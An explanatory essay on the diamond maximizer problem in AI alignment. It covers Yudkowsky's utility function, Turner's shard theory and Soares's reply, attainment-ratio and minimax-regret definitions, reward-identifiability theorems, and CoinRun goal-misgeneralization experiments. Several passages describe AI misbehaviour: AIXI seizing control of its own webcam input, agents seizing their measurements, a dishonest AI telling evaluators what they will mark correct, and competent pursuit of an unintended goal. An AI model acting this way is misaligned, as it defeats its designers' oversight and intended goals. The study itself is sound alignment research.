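# Producing some of a target versus robustly maximizing it in an AI system

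## The diamond maximizer problem

An AI system can make some diamond without robustly maximizing it. For example, it might run a synthesis plant and fill a warehouse with diamonds, but use most of its electricity to play chess. A robust maximizer would use everything within its reach to make as much diamond as it could, and would keep doing so in circumstances its designers hadn't anticipated.

Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, use diamond as a simple example of a target, meaning a thing in the world that designers want an AI to produce. They use it to ask whether success at making some of a target is evidence that anyone knows how to build a machine that maximizes it.

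### Utility, reward and shards

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the rule counts diamonds, an outcome with five diamonds gets a 5. A maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility out of all the options it can find. An option's expected utility is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Given a choice between three diamonds for certain and an even chance of ten or nothing, a diamond maximizer takes the gamble, because its expected utility is five rather than three.

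Programmers usually make a modern AI system by training a neural network, not by writing down a utility function. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, a program lets the network act, assigns a number called a reward to what it did, and adjusts the network's internal settings so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward shapes the network during training, but it does not alone determine what the finished network pursues.

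Suppose a robot earns reward for approaching diamonds. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, whose *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a training scheme of this kind, points out that the robot might learn to approach gems, shiny objects, or objects of any sort. If every shiny object in the training rooms is a diamond, a robot that approaches shiny objects earns the same reward as one that approaches diamonds. Shininess is then a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in that matches the target in some conditions but not in others.

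Turner uses the word "shard" for a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. His example is a person who wants pretzels only when near a bag of them. A trained agent may have many shards, and the robot in Turner's story ends up with some for diamonds and others for power, games and human approval. Maximizing the number of diamonds would be a poor description of how such an agent makes choices, even if it made a great many diamonds.

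### The problem as Yudkowsky posed it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, were using the diamond example by 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (2014) imagined rating an AI by how much diamond its surroundings contain after it has acted on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed the full problem in *Diamond maximizer*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He asked for a description of a program that, on a sufficiently powerful computer, would bring about "around as much diamond as is physically possible for an agent to create."

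He defined the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds made of shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom, in turn, is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility function covers the whole history of the universe. It adds up, over all carbon atoms, the time each one spends in that fourfold arrangement:

U(h) = T₁(h) + T₂(h) + T₃(h) + …

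Here h is a complete history of the universe, and Tᵢ(h) is the total time that carbon atom number i spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms in that history. Yudkowsky measures this time as a "Minkowskian interval", a quantity from relativity that here equals the time a clock travelling with the atom would show. Duration therefore counts as much as quantity. A gram of diamond that lasts a thousand years adds about as much utility as a kilogram that lasts one year, so a maximizer has reason to start early and protect the diamond it has made.

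The definition does not have to match the everyday word in every case. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has a central carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms, and that atom would count as diamond. But only one in five carbon atoms in neopentane would count, compared with nearly all of those in a large diamond crystal, so an agent trying to raise the total would still make crystals. Yudkowsky accepts any crisp definition, provided that people would recognise whatever maximizes it as diamond.

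An error in an early version of the article shows why that condition matters. The article said "three" where it should have said "four", and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked in the comments whether the number was right. Carbon in which each atom is bonded to exactly three others is graphite, so an agent that faithfully maximized the uncorrected function would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

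The problem uses diamond because it is easier to define than the things people want from an AI, such as human flourishing. If an attempt to build an AI that promotes flourishing failed, the cause could be a failure to define flourishing or a failure to make the machine pursue it. Choosing diamond mostly removes the first difficulty. Yudkowsky argues that the problem remains extremely hard even so, and that the complexity of human values therefore cannot be the whole difficulty in alignment. His argument seems right, though the fact that the problem is unsolved does not prove that it is hard, and he does not estimate how much easier diamond is. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the article that he was sceptical that the problem was much easier than "what we really care about."

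### What unlimited computing removes

Yudkowsky also lets the program run on a computer larger than any that could physically exist. This removes every difficulty caused by limited computing power. The program can work through every plan, so it does not need to find shortcuts, learn from few examples or guess which plans deserve a closer look.

Another Arbital article, *Unbounded analysis*, defends the assumption with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations, which is finite but far too large for any real machine. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, and engineers needed several new ideas to get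 there. Still, Shannon understood what work a chess program has to do, which Poe had not. According to the article, people who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less.

That last step is sound, but it does not show that the idealized solution has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein, who use the same chess example, grant that application has preceded theory in many fields. *Unbounded analysis* also warns that mistakes in such a program are more likely to go unnoticed because nobody can run it.

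AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an unbounded program for a related problem, maximizing reward. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But the reward is itself one of the inputs, and Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why this makes AIXI no help with maximizing diamond. If the designers connect AIXI to a webcam and have it maximize pictures of diamonds, it will arrange for the webcam to receive pictures of diamonds. Soares and Fallenstein similarly expect any agent that scores well on a measure computed from its observations to find clever ways to seize control of those observations. Yudkowsky's utility function therefore has to be about the universe, not about what the agent's sensors report.

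Arbital also describes how an agent with such a utility function would choose. It would keep many models of the universe, each one a system of atoms, and assign each a probability, which it would update as sensory data came in. For each possible action, it would run every model forward, count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours at each moment up to some time horizon, and average the counts, weighted by the models' probabilities. It would then take the action with the highest average. With enough computing power, the agent could calculate all this directly, but the counting step works only if the models describe the world in terms of atoms.

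That is one of the difficulties that unlimited computing leaves in place. Yudkowsky's computer is enormous but still physical, a part of the universe that the program acts on, and most of the others on his list arise from this or from the presence of other agents:

- *Reflective stability*: an agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor must choose only versions that still maximize diamond.
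- The *anvil problem*: AIXI cannot conceive that an outside event might alter its own computation, and so might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.
- Subagents: while it searches for plans, an agent may start up other optimizers inside itself, which, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns, cause trouble if they become powerful and have different goals.
- Newcomblike problems: other agents may predict what the maximizer will do and act on the prediction, which upsets the usual rules for choosing the best action.
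- Logical uncertainty: the agent must assign probabilities to the results of computations it cannot carry out, such as those of another agent as large as itself.
- Naturalized induction: it must learn about a universe that contains it, where the standard theory of learning places the learner outside.
- Ontology identification: it must find diamond within its own model of the world, even if, as in a case that de Blanc (2011) describes, a change of physics leaves no atoms in that model.

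Yudkowsky also offers a simpler version, the unreflective diamond maximizer. Its computer is separate from the rest of the universe, so nothing outside can damage or alter it, and it meets no agents that predict its choices. These conditions remove most of the listed difficulties. He thinks it plausible that ontology identification is the main one left, and he considered even this version unsolved.

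### Soares's three achievements

Seven years later Turner published his training scheme, and on 13 October 2022 Soares answered it in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*. Most of the answer concerns whether the scheme would work. Its closing remarks concern what would count as having solved the problem, and there Soares separates three things a designer might achieve:

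1. an AI that makes a little diamond;
2. an AI that probably makes a decent amount of diamond, while it also spends a lot of other resources on a lot of other things;
3. an AI that definitely optimizes for one particular simple thing, in this case diamond.

He says the second is more progress than the first, but that neither is the diamond maximization problem, which asks for the third.

His reason is mainly about what solving the problem would teach. MIRI posed it, he writes, on the theory that whoever could solve it, even in an unrealistically simple model with an absurd amount of computing power, would have learned something significant about "how to point cognition at targets in general." He does not elaborate, but presumably someone who had solved the problem could say which part of the program specifies diamond and why the rest of the program works toward whatever that part specifies.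 They could then substitute another simple target and expect the machine to pursue it. Someone whose training run had produced an AI of the second kind would have the diamond, and perhaps a recipe for getting more, but might not know why the AI came to make diamond, what else it is after, or whether the recipe would work for a different target. Soares accordingly says that even if Turner's scheme worked a little, it would not seem to him to teach the insights that someone who knew how to aim an idealized agent would have.

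The third achievement requires that the designers choose the target. A machine that steadily maximized some other physical structure would be a maximizer, but it would not solve this problem.

Turner had not tried for the third achievement. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* opens by describing its aim as an AI that makes "lots of diamonds" and adds that it is fine if the AI does not maximize them. In a footnote, he calls pure diamond maximizers "anti-natural", by which he seems to mean that training does not tend to produce such minds, and says that they are at least not the first kind of success to try for. He added his bluntest statement, that the story "is not trying to get a diamond maximizer", on 16 December 2022, two months after Soares wrote, but his aim was already clear. In his reply beneath *Contra shard theory*, he said that he had never claimed to solve the maximization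 problem and that he thought MIRI had made a serious mistake in choosing it. So on this one point, Soares was judging the scheme by a standard Turner had already declined. Turner wanted an AI for which diamond is a strong goal among others, and he took the counterpart for human purposes to be an AI "which really helps people, among other goals", without being a perfect maximizer of human values.

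## Making some diamond, making much, and maximizing

Turner hoped for lots of diamonds, which is an amount, but whether an agent maximizes diamond depends on how much it makes compared with how much it could have made. A hundred tonnes might be the most a laboratory can make, or almost nothing for an agent with a whole planet to work on. Neither Turner nor Soares gives a formula for the difference between making a lot and maximizing, so the definitions below go further than either of them did.

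### Definitions

An agent's policy, written π, is its rule for acting, which settles what the agent does next given everything it has observed. A condition, c, is a complete setting in which the agent might have to work, including the materials, the tools, the other agents present and any accidents along the way. D(π, c) is the expected amount of diamond that the policy produces in condition c, and M(c) is the largest expected amount that any policy available to the agent would produce there. The attainment ratio divides one by the other:

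A(π, c) = D(π, c) / M(c)

It lies between 0 and 1, and it has no value where M(c) is zero, so those conditions drop out. For a stated class of conditions:

- An agent *makes some* diamond if D(π, c) > 0 in at least one condition in the class.
- It *makes much* diamond in a condition if D(π, c) ≥ K there, where K is an amount that the designers choose, such as 100 tonnes.
- It *robustly maximizes* diamond if A(π, c) ≥ 1 − ε in every condition in the class, where ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.01.

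Making some diamond means producing more than none in at least one condition, whereas robustly maximizing it means producing nearly as much as possible in every condition. An agent can meet the stronger standard for amount or for range of conditions without meeting both. One that makes a single gram wherever it goes produces diamond in every condition, but it doesn't robustly maximize because it could make much more. One that makes as much as possible in one laboratory and none anywhere else also falls short, because it maximizes in only one condition.

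The definition uses expected amounts, so a high attainment ratio does not guarantee that an agent will produce any diamonds. In the earlier choice between three diamonds for certain and an even chance of ten or nothing, the agent that gambles has an attainment ratio of 1, although it gets nothing half the time. The agent that takes the three has a ratio of 3/5.

The score also depends heavily on which policies count as available. If only policies that the agent's own hardware can run count, a robot of limited intelligence locked in a shed with one seed crystal may score 1 by growing the crystal. Yudkowsky's problem sets M(c) much higher, at what is physically possible for any agent. By that standard, the robot does badly if a cleverer agent could have escaped the shed. The lower standard is better for judging whether an agent is doing its best, and the higher one for judging whether anyone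 has solved Yudkowsky's problem.

An agent can also fall short of the maximum because it lacks information. Suppose it may open only one of two vaults. One holds enough carbon for 100 tonnes of diamond, the other is empty, and nothing indicates which is which. M(c) is 100 tonnes wherever the carbon is, because some policy opens the right vault. But an agent that cannot tell the two cases apart can do no better than choose at random, which gives it an expected 50 tonnes and a ratio of 0.5 in both cases. No agent could robustly maximize over that pair of conditions, so it seems wrong to count this as a failure of the agent. Comparing the agent only with policies that have the same information fixes the problem.

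### Five agents in three places

Suppose the most diamond anyone could make is 100 tonnes in a familiar laboratory, 1,000 tonnes in a new factory and 1,000,000 tonnes on an unfamiliar planet. Five agents work in all three places.

The maximizer makes all the diamond it can. The mixed-goal agent has diamond as one of several goals and always makes a tenth of what is possible. The familiar-settings agent matches the maximizer in the laboratory and the factory, where the equipment is similar, but makes nothing on the planet. The glitter agent's goal is to make glittering stones. In the laboratory it can make only diamonds. In the factory it uses a tenth of the capacity for another kind of stone, and on the planet it makes only a glittering mineral that is easier to produce than diamond. The satisficer, an agent that accepts any option reaching a set level, stops at 100 tonnes everywhere.

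| Agent | Laboratory (limit 100 t) | Factory (limit 1,000 t) | Planet (limit 1,000,000 t) | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Mixed-goal agent | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Familiar-settings agent | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Glitter agent | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0001 |

In the laboratory, four of the agents tie at 100 tonnes, and the mixed-goal agent looks by far the worst. But its lowest ratio is 0.1, which is second only to the maximizer's and a thousand times the satisficer's. On the planet, it makes a hundred times as much diamond as the factory could ever produce. A trial in the factory would show that the glitter agent and the satisficer make less than the maximizer, but the familiar-settings agent would still match it.

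The ranking depends on how the designers combine the results. If they average each agent's ratios over the three places, the mixed-goal agent comes last with 0.1, behind the satisficer (0.37), the glitter agent (0.63) and the familiar-settings agent (0.67). If they add up tonnes instead, the mixed-goal agent is second again, with 100,110, and the satisficer is last with 300. The lowest ratio is the right figure for testing a claim that an agent robustly maximizes, since a single bad condition refutes it. Someone who only wants diamond, and expects the agent to spend nearly all its time in the laboratory, would do better to weight each place by its likelihood, and might reasonably choose the glitter agent over the mixed-goal one.

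### Regret

Researchers in reinforcement learning already use a standard close to this one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a policy's expected regret in a condition as the best expected return that any policy could get there, minus the return that this policy gets. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.) If the return is simply the amount of diamond, then

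G(π, c) = M(c) − D(π, c)

where G is the regret. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret, over all conditions, is as small as possible. Dividing the equation by M(c) gives G(π, c) / M(c) = 1 − A(π, c). Robust maximization therefore amounts to keeping regret at or below ε in every condition, once each condition has been rescaled so that its limit is 1.

The rescaling matters when the limits differ as much as they do in the example. An agent that makes 99% of what is possible everywhere has a largest regret of 10,000 tonnes, on the planet. An agent that makes nothing in the laboratory or the factory but 999,000 tonnes on the planet has a largest regret of only 1,000 tonnes, so plain minimax regret ranks it higher, even though its ratio is zero in two of the three places. If tonnes of diamond are all that count, that ranking is defensible. The ratio is more useful for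 judging whether an agent tries as hard as it can to make diamond wherever it is placed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a good average is a weaker guarantee than a good worst case. They imagine a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for going to the cheese. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is elsewhere, and let the return in any maze lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best may therefore accept this one if α is no greater than ε. If the mouse is then placed in mazes where the cheese is mostly elsewhere, its return can be far below the best possible.

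Minimax regret closes this gap. Suppose an adversary chooses the mazes to maximize the mouse's regret. Against a mouse that ignores cheese, it would choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner, however rare they were in the original mix. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy does as well as possible in every maze and so has no regret. A policy within ε of that worst-case optimum is therefore within ε of the best in each maze, and in any mixture of them. This is nearly the "every condition" clause in the definition of robust maximization. The guarantee covers only the mazes that the adversary can choose from, so it doesn't extend to a planet that the designers left out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward correctly favours the true goal in all of those mazes.

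Their experiments with neural networks in simulated mazes roughly matched the theorems. With the standard method, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mix, the networks kept pursuing the corner unless the two goals differed in at least about 10% of the training mazes. With methods that select high-regret mazes, 1% was enough. The strongest of these methods combined an adversary that could edit mazes with a program that computed the exact best possible return in each maze. With this method, the networks learned to pursue the true goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

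Outside such experiments, nobody has a program that computes the best possible return. A more realistic version of the method estimated the maximum as the highest return achieved so far in a maze. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, that estimate misled the maze-editing adversary, because high returns rarely came by chance in the mazes that mattered. The standard method did better. The attainment ratio also depends on knowing the maximum, M(c), which a researcher can calculate for a small maze but not for an unfamiliar planet. The ratio therefore makes a claim of maximization precise, but in most cases nobody can measure it.

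A worst-case figure can also hide room for improvement. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning can stall once an agent has minimized its largest regret. The adversary then keeps choosing conditions where the agent cannot improve, even though the agent could still do better in others. In the vault example, an agent that gets half the possible diamond there and all of it elsewhere has the same lowest ratio, 0.5, as an agent that gets half everywhere. Requiring a ratio close to 1 avoids this problem, since it leaves at most ε to gain in any condition. If no agent can reach such a ratio, reporting all the ratios is better than reporting only the lowest.

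### Improbability and convergence

Regret and the attainment ratio both compare an agent with the best it could have done. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, compares it with chance. He ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, counts those at least as good as the one that came about, and divides by the total number of outcomes. The smaller this fraction, the less likely it is that a random pick would have done as well. To express the result in bits, he takes the base-two logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal:

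bits = log₂ (all outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization power. Achieving the best outcome would count as 3 bits.

Bits depend on an outcome's rank, not on its quantity of diamond. If the eight possible outcomes are one to eight tonnes, the second-best is seven tonnes and its attainment ratio is 0.875. If the best outcome is instead 1,000 tonnes and the others are unchanged, the ratio for seven tonnes falls to 0.007, but an agent that achieves it still gets 2 bits. A high score therefore does not establish that an agent came near the maximum. Yudkowsky notes that someone who knows the agent's utility function, and not just its order of preference, could instead measure how improbably high a plan's expected utility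 is among all possible plans. That would use quantity to rank gambles, but the result would still be a rank.

One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the figure seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. The objection has some force when comparing agents across spaces of different sizes. An agent that achieves the best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, while one that achieves the hundredth-best of 1,024 scores about 3.4, even though only the second could have done better. Another reader noted that wealth and power also help people bring about unlikely things. Dividing by M(c) partly corrects for this, because an agent with more resources has a higher limit to meet.

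The measure also requires specifying a preference ordering first. On the planet, the glitter agent scores highly by its own preferences but not at all if outcomes are ranked by how much diamond they contain. If an observer could choose the preferences after the event, any result would look like a success. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence. An observer who declares that a mind wanted exactly that sequence can credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky replies that we should ascribe a goal to a mind only if describing what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what happens next.

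A third account is about recovery from disturbance. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats the agent and its surroundings as one physical system. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

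On this account, optimization is a matter of degree. A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. An intelligent robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so adding the robot makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance. But it also makes the system fragile in new ways. Changing a single sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. The robot is retargetable, unlike the valley alone. Retargetability is close to what Soares hoped solving the diamond problem would teach.

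Flint's definition resembles the "every condition" part of robust maximization, since one can treat each disturbance as a further condition, but it has no counterpart to "nearly all that is possible". If the target configurations are those with 100 tonnes of diamond, the satisficer meets the definition very well. It reaches them in the laboratory, in the factory and on the planet, and would presumably replace a tonne if someone stole it. To describe a maximizer in the same terms, one has to define the target configurations as those that contain nearly as much diamond as was possible from each starting point. Flint's example of a person trying to make money raises a similar problem, since he observes that there is no upper bound and so no fixed point at which the process would settle.

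The definition may also be too narrow. One commenter objected that it requires a process that unfolds over time, whereas a program could solve some optimization problems in a single step. The attainment ratio avoids this problem because it depends only on what the agent produces.

### What "robustly maximizes diamond" requires

The phrase combines three demands, which an agent can fail separately:

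- *Intended target*: the agent pursues diamond, and not something that merely goes along with it.
- *Closeness to the limit*: it makes nearly as much as anyone could.
- *Assurance*: the designers have good grounds to expect both of these in new conditions.

The glitter agent optimizes well, making as many glittering stones as it can in all three places, but it fails on the intended target, which is diamond. The mixed-goal agent and the satisficer make diamond wherever they are, but on the planet they make far less than the maximum possible.

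The familiar-settings agent might make no diamond on the planet because it does not know how to work there, or because its interest in diamond never becomes active and it works skilfully toward something else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, following Christiano, call the loss of competence a benign failure and the competent pursuit of an unintended goal a malign one. The attainment ratio is zero in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart, although the second could be far more dangerous.

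An agent's ratio could be above 1 − ε in every condition without its designers having any reason to think so, but Soares asked for an AI that *definitely* optimizes for diamond. One way to add this assurance to the formula is to choose a second small number, δ (delta), and require the designers' evidence to support a probability of at least 1 − δ that A(π, c) ≥ 1 − ε throughout the class. Even if both numbers were tiny, the claim could still be weak if the class contained only laboratory conditions.

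An exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum, shows that people can agree on what diamond is but have different tasks in mind when they discuss maximizing it. One commenter argued that diamond maximization would not be a hard problem for an AI that included a large language model, apart from the difficulty of instilling the goal through training. The commenter's reasoning was that the language model already encodes what diamond is, down to its crystal structure and isotopes, and that experts could write a detailed specification and debug it. Another commenter replied that an "increaser of diamonds in familiar contexts" would be fairly easy to build, but that maximizing diamond in unfamiliar contexts was harder and seemed to be the problem MIRI cared about. The first commenter then asked which part of the proposal worked only in familiar contexts, since most of it was crystallography.

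That is a fair question about the specification, which does not mention any particular laboratory. But the commenter had already conceded that training might produce an agent that pursues a biased estimate of diamond instead of diamond itself. Such an agent could do well where the estimate was accurate and badly elsewhere, however carefully the experts had written the specification. The proposal addresses how to specify the intended target, but leaves open whether the trained agent would have that target and whether anyone could be confident that it did.

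Participants in the same discussion distinguished maximizing diamond from maximizing anything at all. One doubted that designers could get an AI to maximize any particular thing, even if they did not get to choose what it was. Another replied that the diamond problem does require a chosen target. A participant then asked whether the problem would be easier if any physical structure would do, provided it was the same structure every time and not an internal measure that had correlated with it in the past. The reply was that this version would probably be easier, but that nobody had solved it either. Neither side offered much argument on that point.

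The proviso about a single physical structure is needed because without it, one could describe any agent as maximizing whatever it happens to do, just as one could attribute any sequence of coin flips to a mind. The glitter agent satisfies the proviso if "glittering stone" refers to one definite kind of structure. If the agent's goal is actually a certain pattern of light on its camera, it may make stones in the factory but point a lamp at the lens on the planet.

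## What a record of producing diamond shows about an AI's goal

Suppose designers have put an AI through a thousand tests, and it has made diamond in every one. They might conclude that it will maximize diamond wherever it works. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. The AI made diamond in every test.
2. It made nearly as much each time as it could have.
3. It did so because it was pursuing diamond.
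4. It will pursue diamond just as skilfully in conditions that the tests did not cover.

The record by itself shows only that the AI made diamond. To know whether it made nearly as much as it could have, the designers must also know the maximum it could have made, which they may be able to calculate for a small laboratory.

The reason for the AI's behaviour is harder to establish. The glitter agent and the satisficer match the maximizer in the laboratory, and so would any competent agent whose goal happened to recommend the same actions in all the tests. Bayes's rule shows what the record is worth against such a rival:

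odds after the tests = odds before the tests × P(record | diamond goal) / P(record | rival goal)

Here P(record | goal) is the probability that an AI with that goal would have produced the record. If both goals make the record equally probable, the fraction is 1, and even a thousand tests don't change the odds. The tests are still strong evidence against the hypotheses that the AI cannot make diamond or that it skilfully avoids making it.

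Many patterns of behaviour are consistent with a record of producing diamond. Suppose there are only 20 conditions outside the tests, and in each the AI either makes diamond or does something else. It could then behave in 2²⁰, or about a million, different ways across those conditions. All of them fit the record, and only one makes diamond every time. Most are too bizarre to expect from a trained network, so it may still be possible to infer that the AI would make diamond everywhere. But that inference requires some reason to think that training favours "diamond everywhere" over an equally tidy pattern such as "glittering stones everywhere", and the record does not provide one.

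Even an AI that really was pursuing diamond in the tests might not do so elsewhere, if its interest in diamond is active only in laboratories. (Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about kindness: an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.)

### How little behaviour fixes a goal

Even a longer record may not settle what an AI's goal is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered the longest record possible, where an observer knows the environment perfectly and knows the agent's whole policy, π, meaning what it would do in every state. The observer wants to recover the agent's reward function, R, which here represents what the agent wants. A planner, p, turns the reward function into actions and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function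 together explain the policy if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives. So an observer who knows nothing about the planner cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour.

That planner looks like a cheat, and a sensible observer would prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. This does not help. For an AI that always makes diamond, the available explanations include these:

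- It wants nothing and follows its policy by rote.
- It wants to perform each action for its own sake, and always takes the one with the greatest immediate reward.
- It hates diamond, and is perfectly bad at getting what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations like the first two are always close to the simplest. The diamond-hater comes from putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function of a diamond-lover. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the explanation is only slightly longer. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can perform a few operations such as adding those minus signs. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones.

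The theorem matters less for diamond than it may seem to. An observer who knows the AI's whole policy can predict everything the AI will do in the environment it covers. If the policy makes nearly all the diamond it can in every condition, it meets the definition of robust maximization, even if the AI hates diamond and makes it only because its planner always chooses wrongly. The explanation for the policy matters when someone uses it to predict behaviour beyond the known policy. For instance, if an upgrade repaired that planner, the AI would start destroying diamond. Designers who have only a test record are always making predictions of this kind, but they also know how they trained the AI, and they can reasonably doubt that training would produce a planner that is wrong every time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people successfully judge one another's preferences, and infer that people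 must share assumptions about what counts as rational that they could not have learned from observation alone.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the opposite assumption, that the observer knows how the agent plans. It also assumes finite environments and unlimited data. If the agent plans optimally, its behaviour rules out the diamond-hater and every other reward function that would have made different actions best. An observer who sees the complete optimal policy still can't distinguish between reward functions that have the same best actions in every state.

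An observer who sees only where the agent goes learns less, because the reward in states the agent never visits could be almost anything, as long as it is not high enough to draw the agent there. For example, an AI that never leaves the laboratory has shown that it does not prefer what it could get by leaving, but it has shown very little about what it would do outside.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. One can add a bonus for moving toward a diamond and take it back for moving away, and the best policy stays the same in every environment. In symbols, the new reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

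R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where R₁ is the old reward, Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Another kind of ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a furnace produces diamond half the time and graphite half the time, and the agent can either run it or do another job worth 4 units of reward. One agent values diamond at 10 and graphite at 0, and another values graphite at 10 and diamond at 0. Both expect 5 units from the furnace, so both run it every day and make the same amount of diamond. The designers then install a better furnace that produces diamond 90% of the time. The diamond-lover now expects 9 units and keeps working, while the graphite-lover expects 1 and takes the other job.

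Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the possible results of some actions have different probabilities in a new environment than in the old one, then some reward function that fits all the behaviour in the old environment will give those actions any chosen expected rewards in the new one. Their proof requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, which seems reasonable for diamond, since what matters is whether the furnace produces it. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this kind of ambiguity disappears. The ambiguity also shrinks as the observer gathers data from more environments. One day with the better furnace would distinguish the two agents. More environments do not help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer in the same way, because a diamond-hater that always blunders can blunder in every one of them.

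A more recent theorem, from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), concerns training an AI to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot check. In the paper's example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about sunshine, which the reports do not measure. An honest AI gives its own best guess, while a dishonest one gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as correct. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both can earn full marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if the feedback is perfect. The corresponding danger with diamond is an AI that makes whatever its inspectors would certify as diamond. But the theorem does not show that a dishonest AI is likely, and a training method with a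 strong enough tendency toward honesty might nearly always succeed.

### The CoinRun experiments

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first demonstrations that training can produce the wrong goal in practice. Goal misgeneralization means that an AI keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

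Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places within the character's reach. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

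It nevertheless picked up many coins, because they often lay in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could be due to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, so the 59.13% doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek coins. The trained agent also kept moving right after passing a coin. But Langosco and colleagues found that their own agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so their agent may have had a weak attraction to coins.

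These figures show that even a test with a moved coin can be weak evidence. Suppose an agent that seeks coins would get 95% of them. Each coin an agent collects then multiplies the odds that it seeks coins rather than ignores them by only 0.95/0.555, or about 1.7, and each coin it misses divides those odds by about 9. In the original levels, where both kinds of agent reach the coin equally often, a success does not change the odds.

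The agents improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and they improved further with larger shares. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere in the test levels.

Such small amounts of variety do not always work. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In the maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the 10% threshold for standard training held in two of the games, but about 1% was enough in the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. Nobody has a general rule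 for how much variety is needed, so designers cannot assume that 2% will be enough for diamond.

### Which goal the agent learns instead

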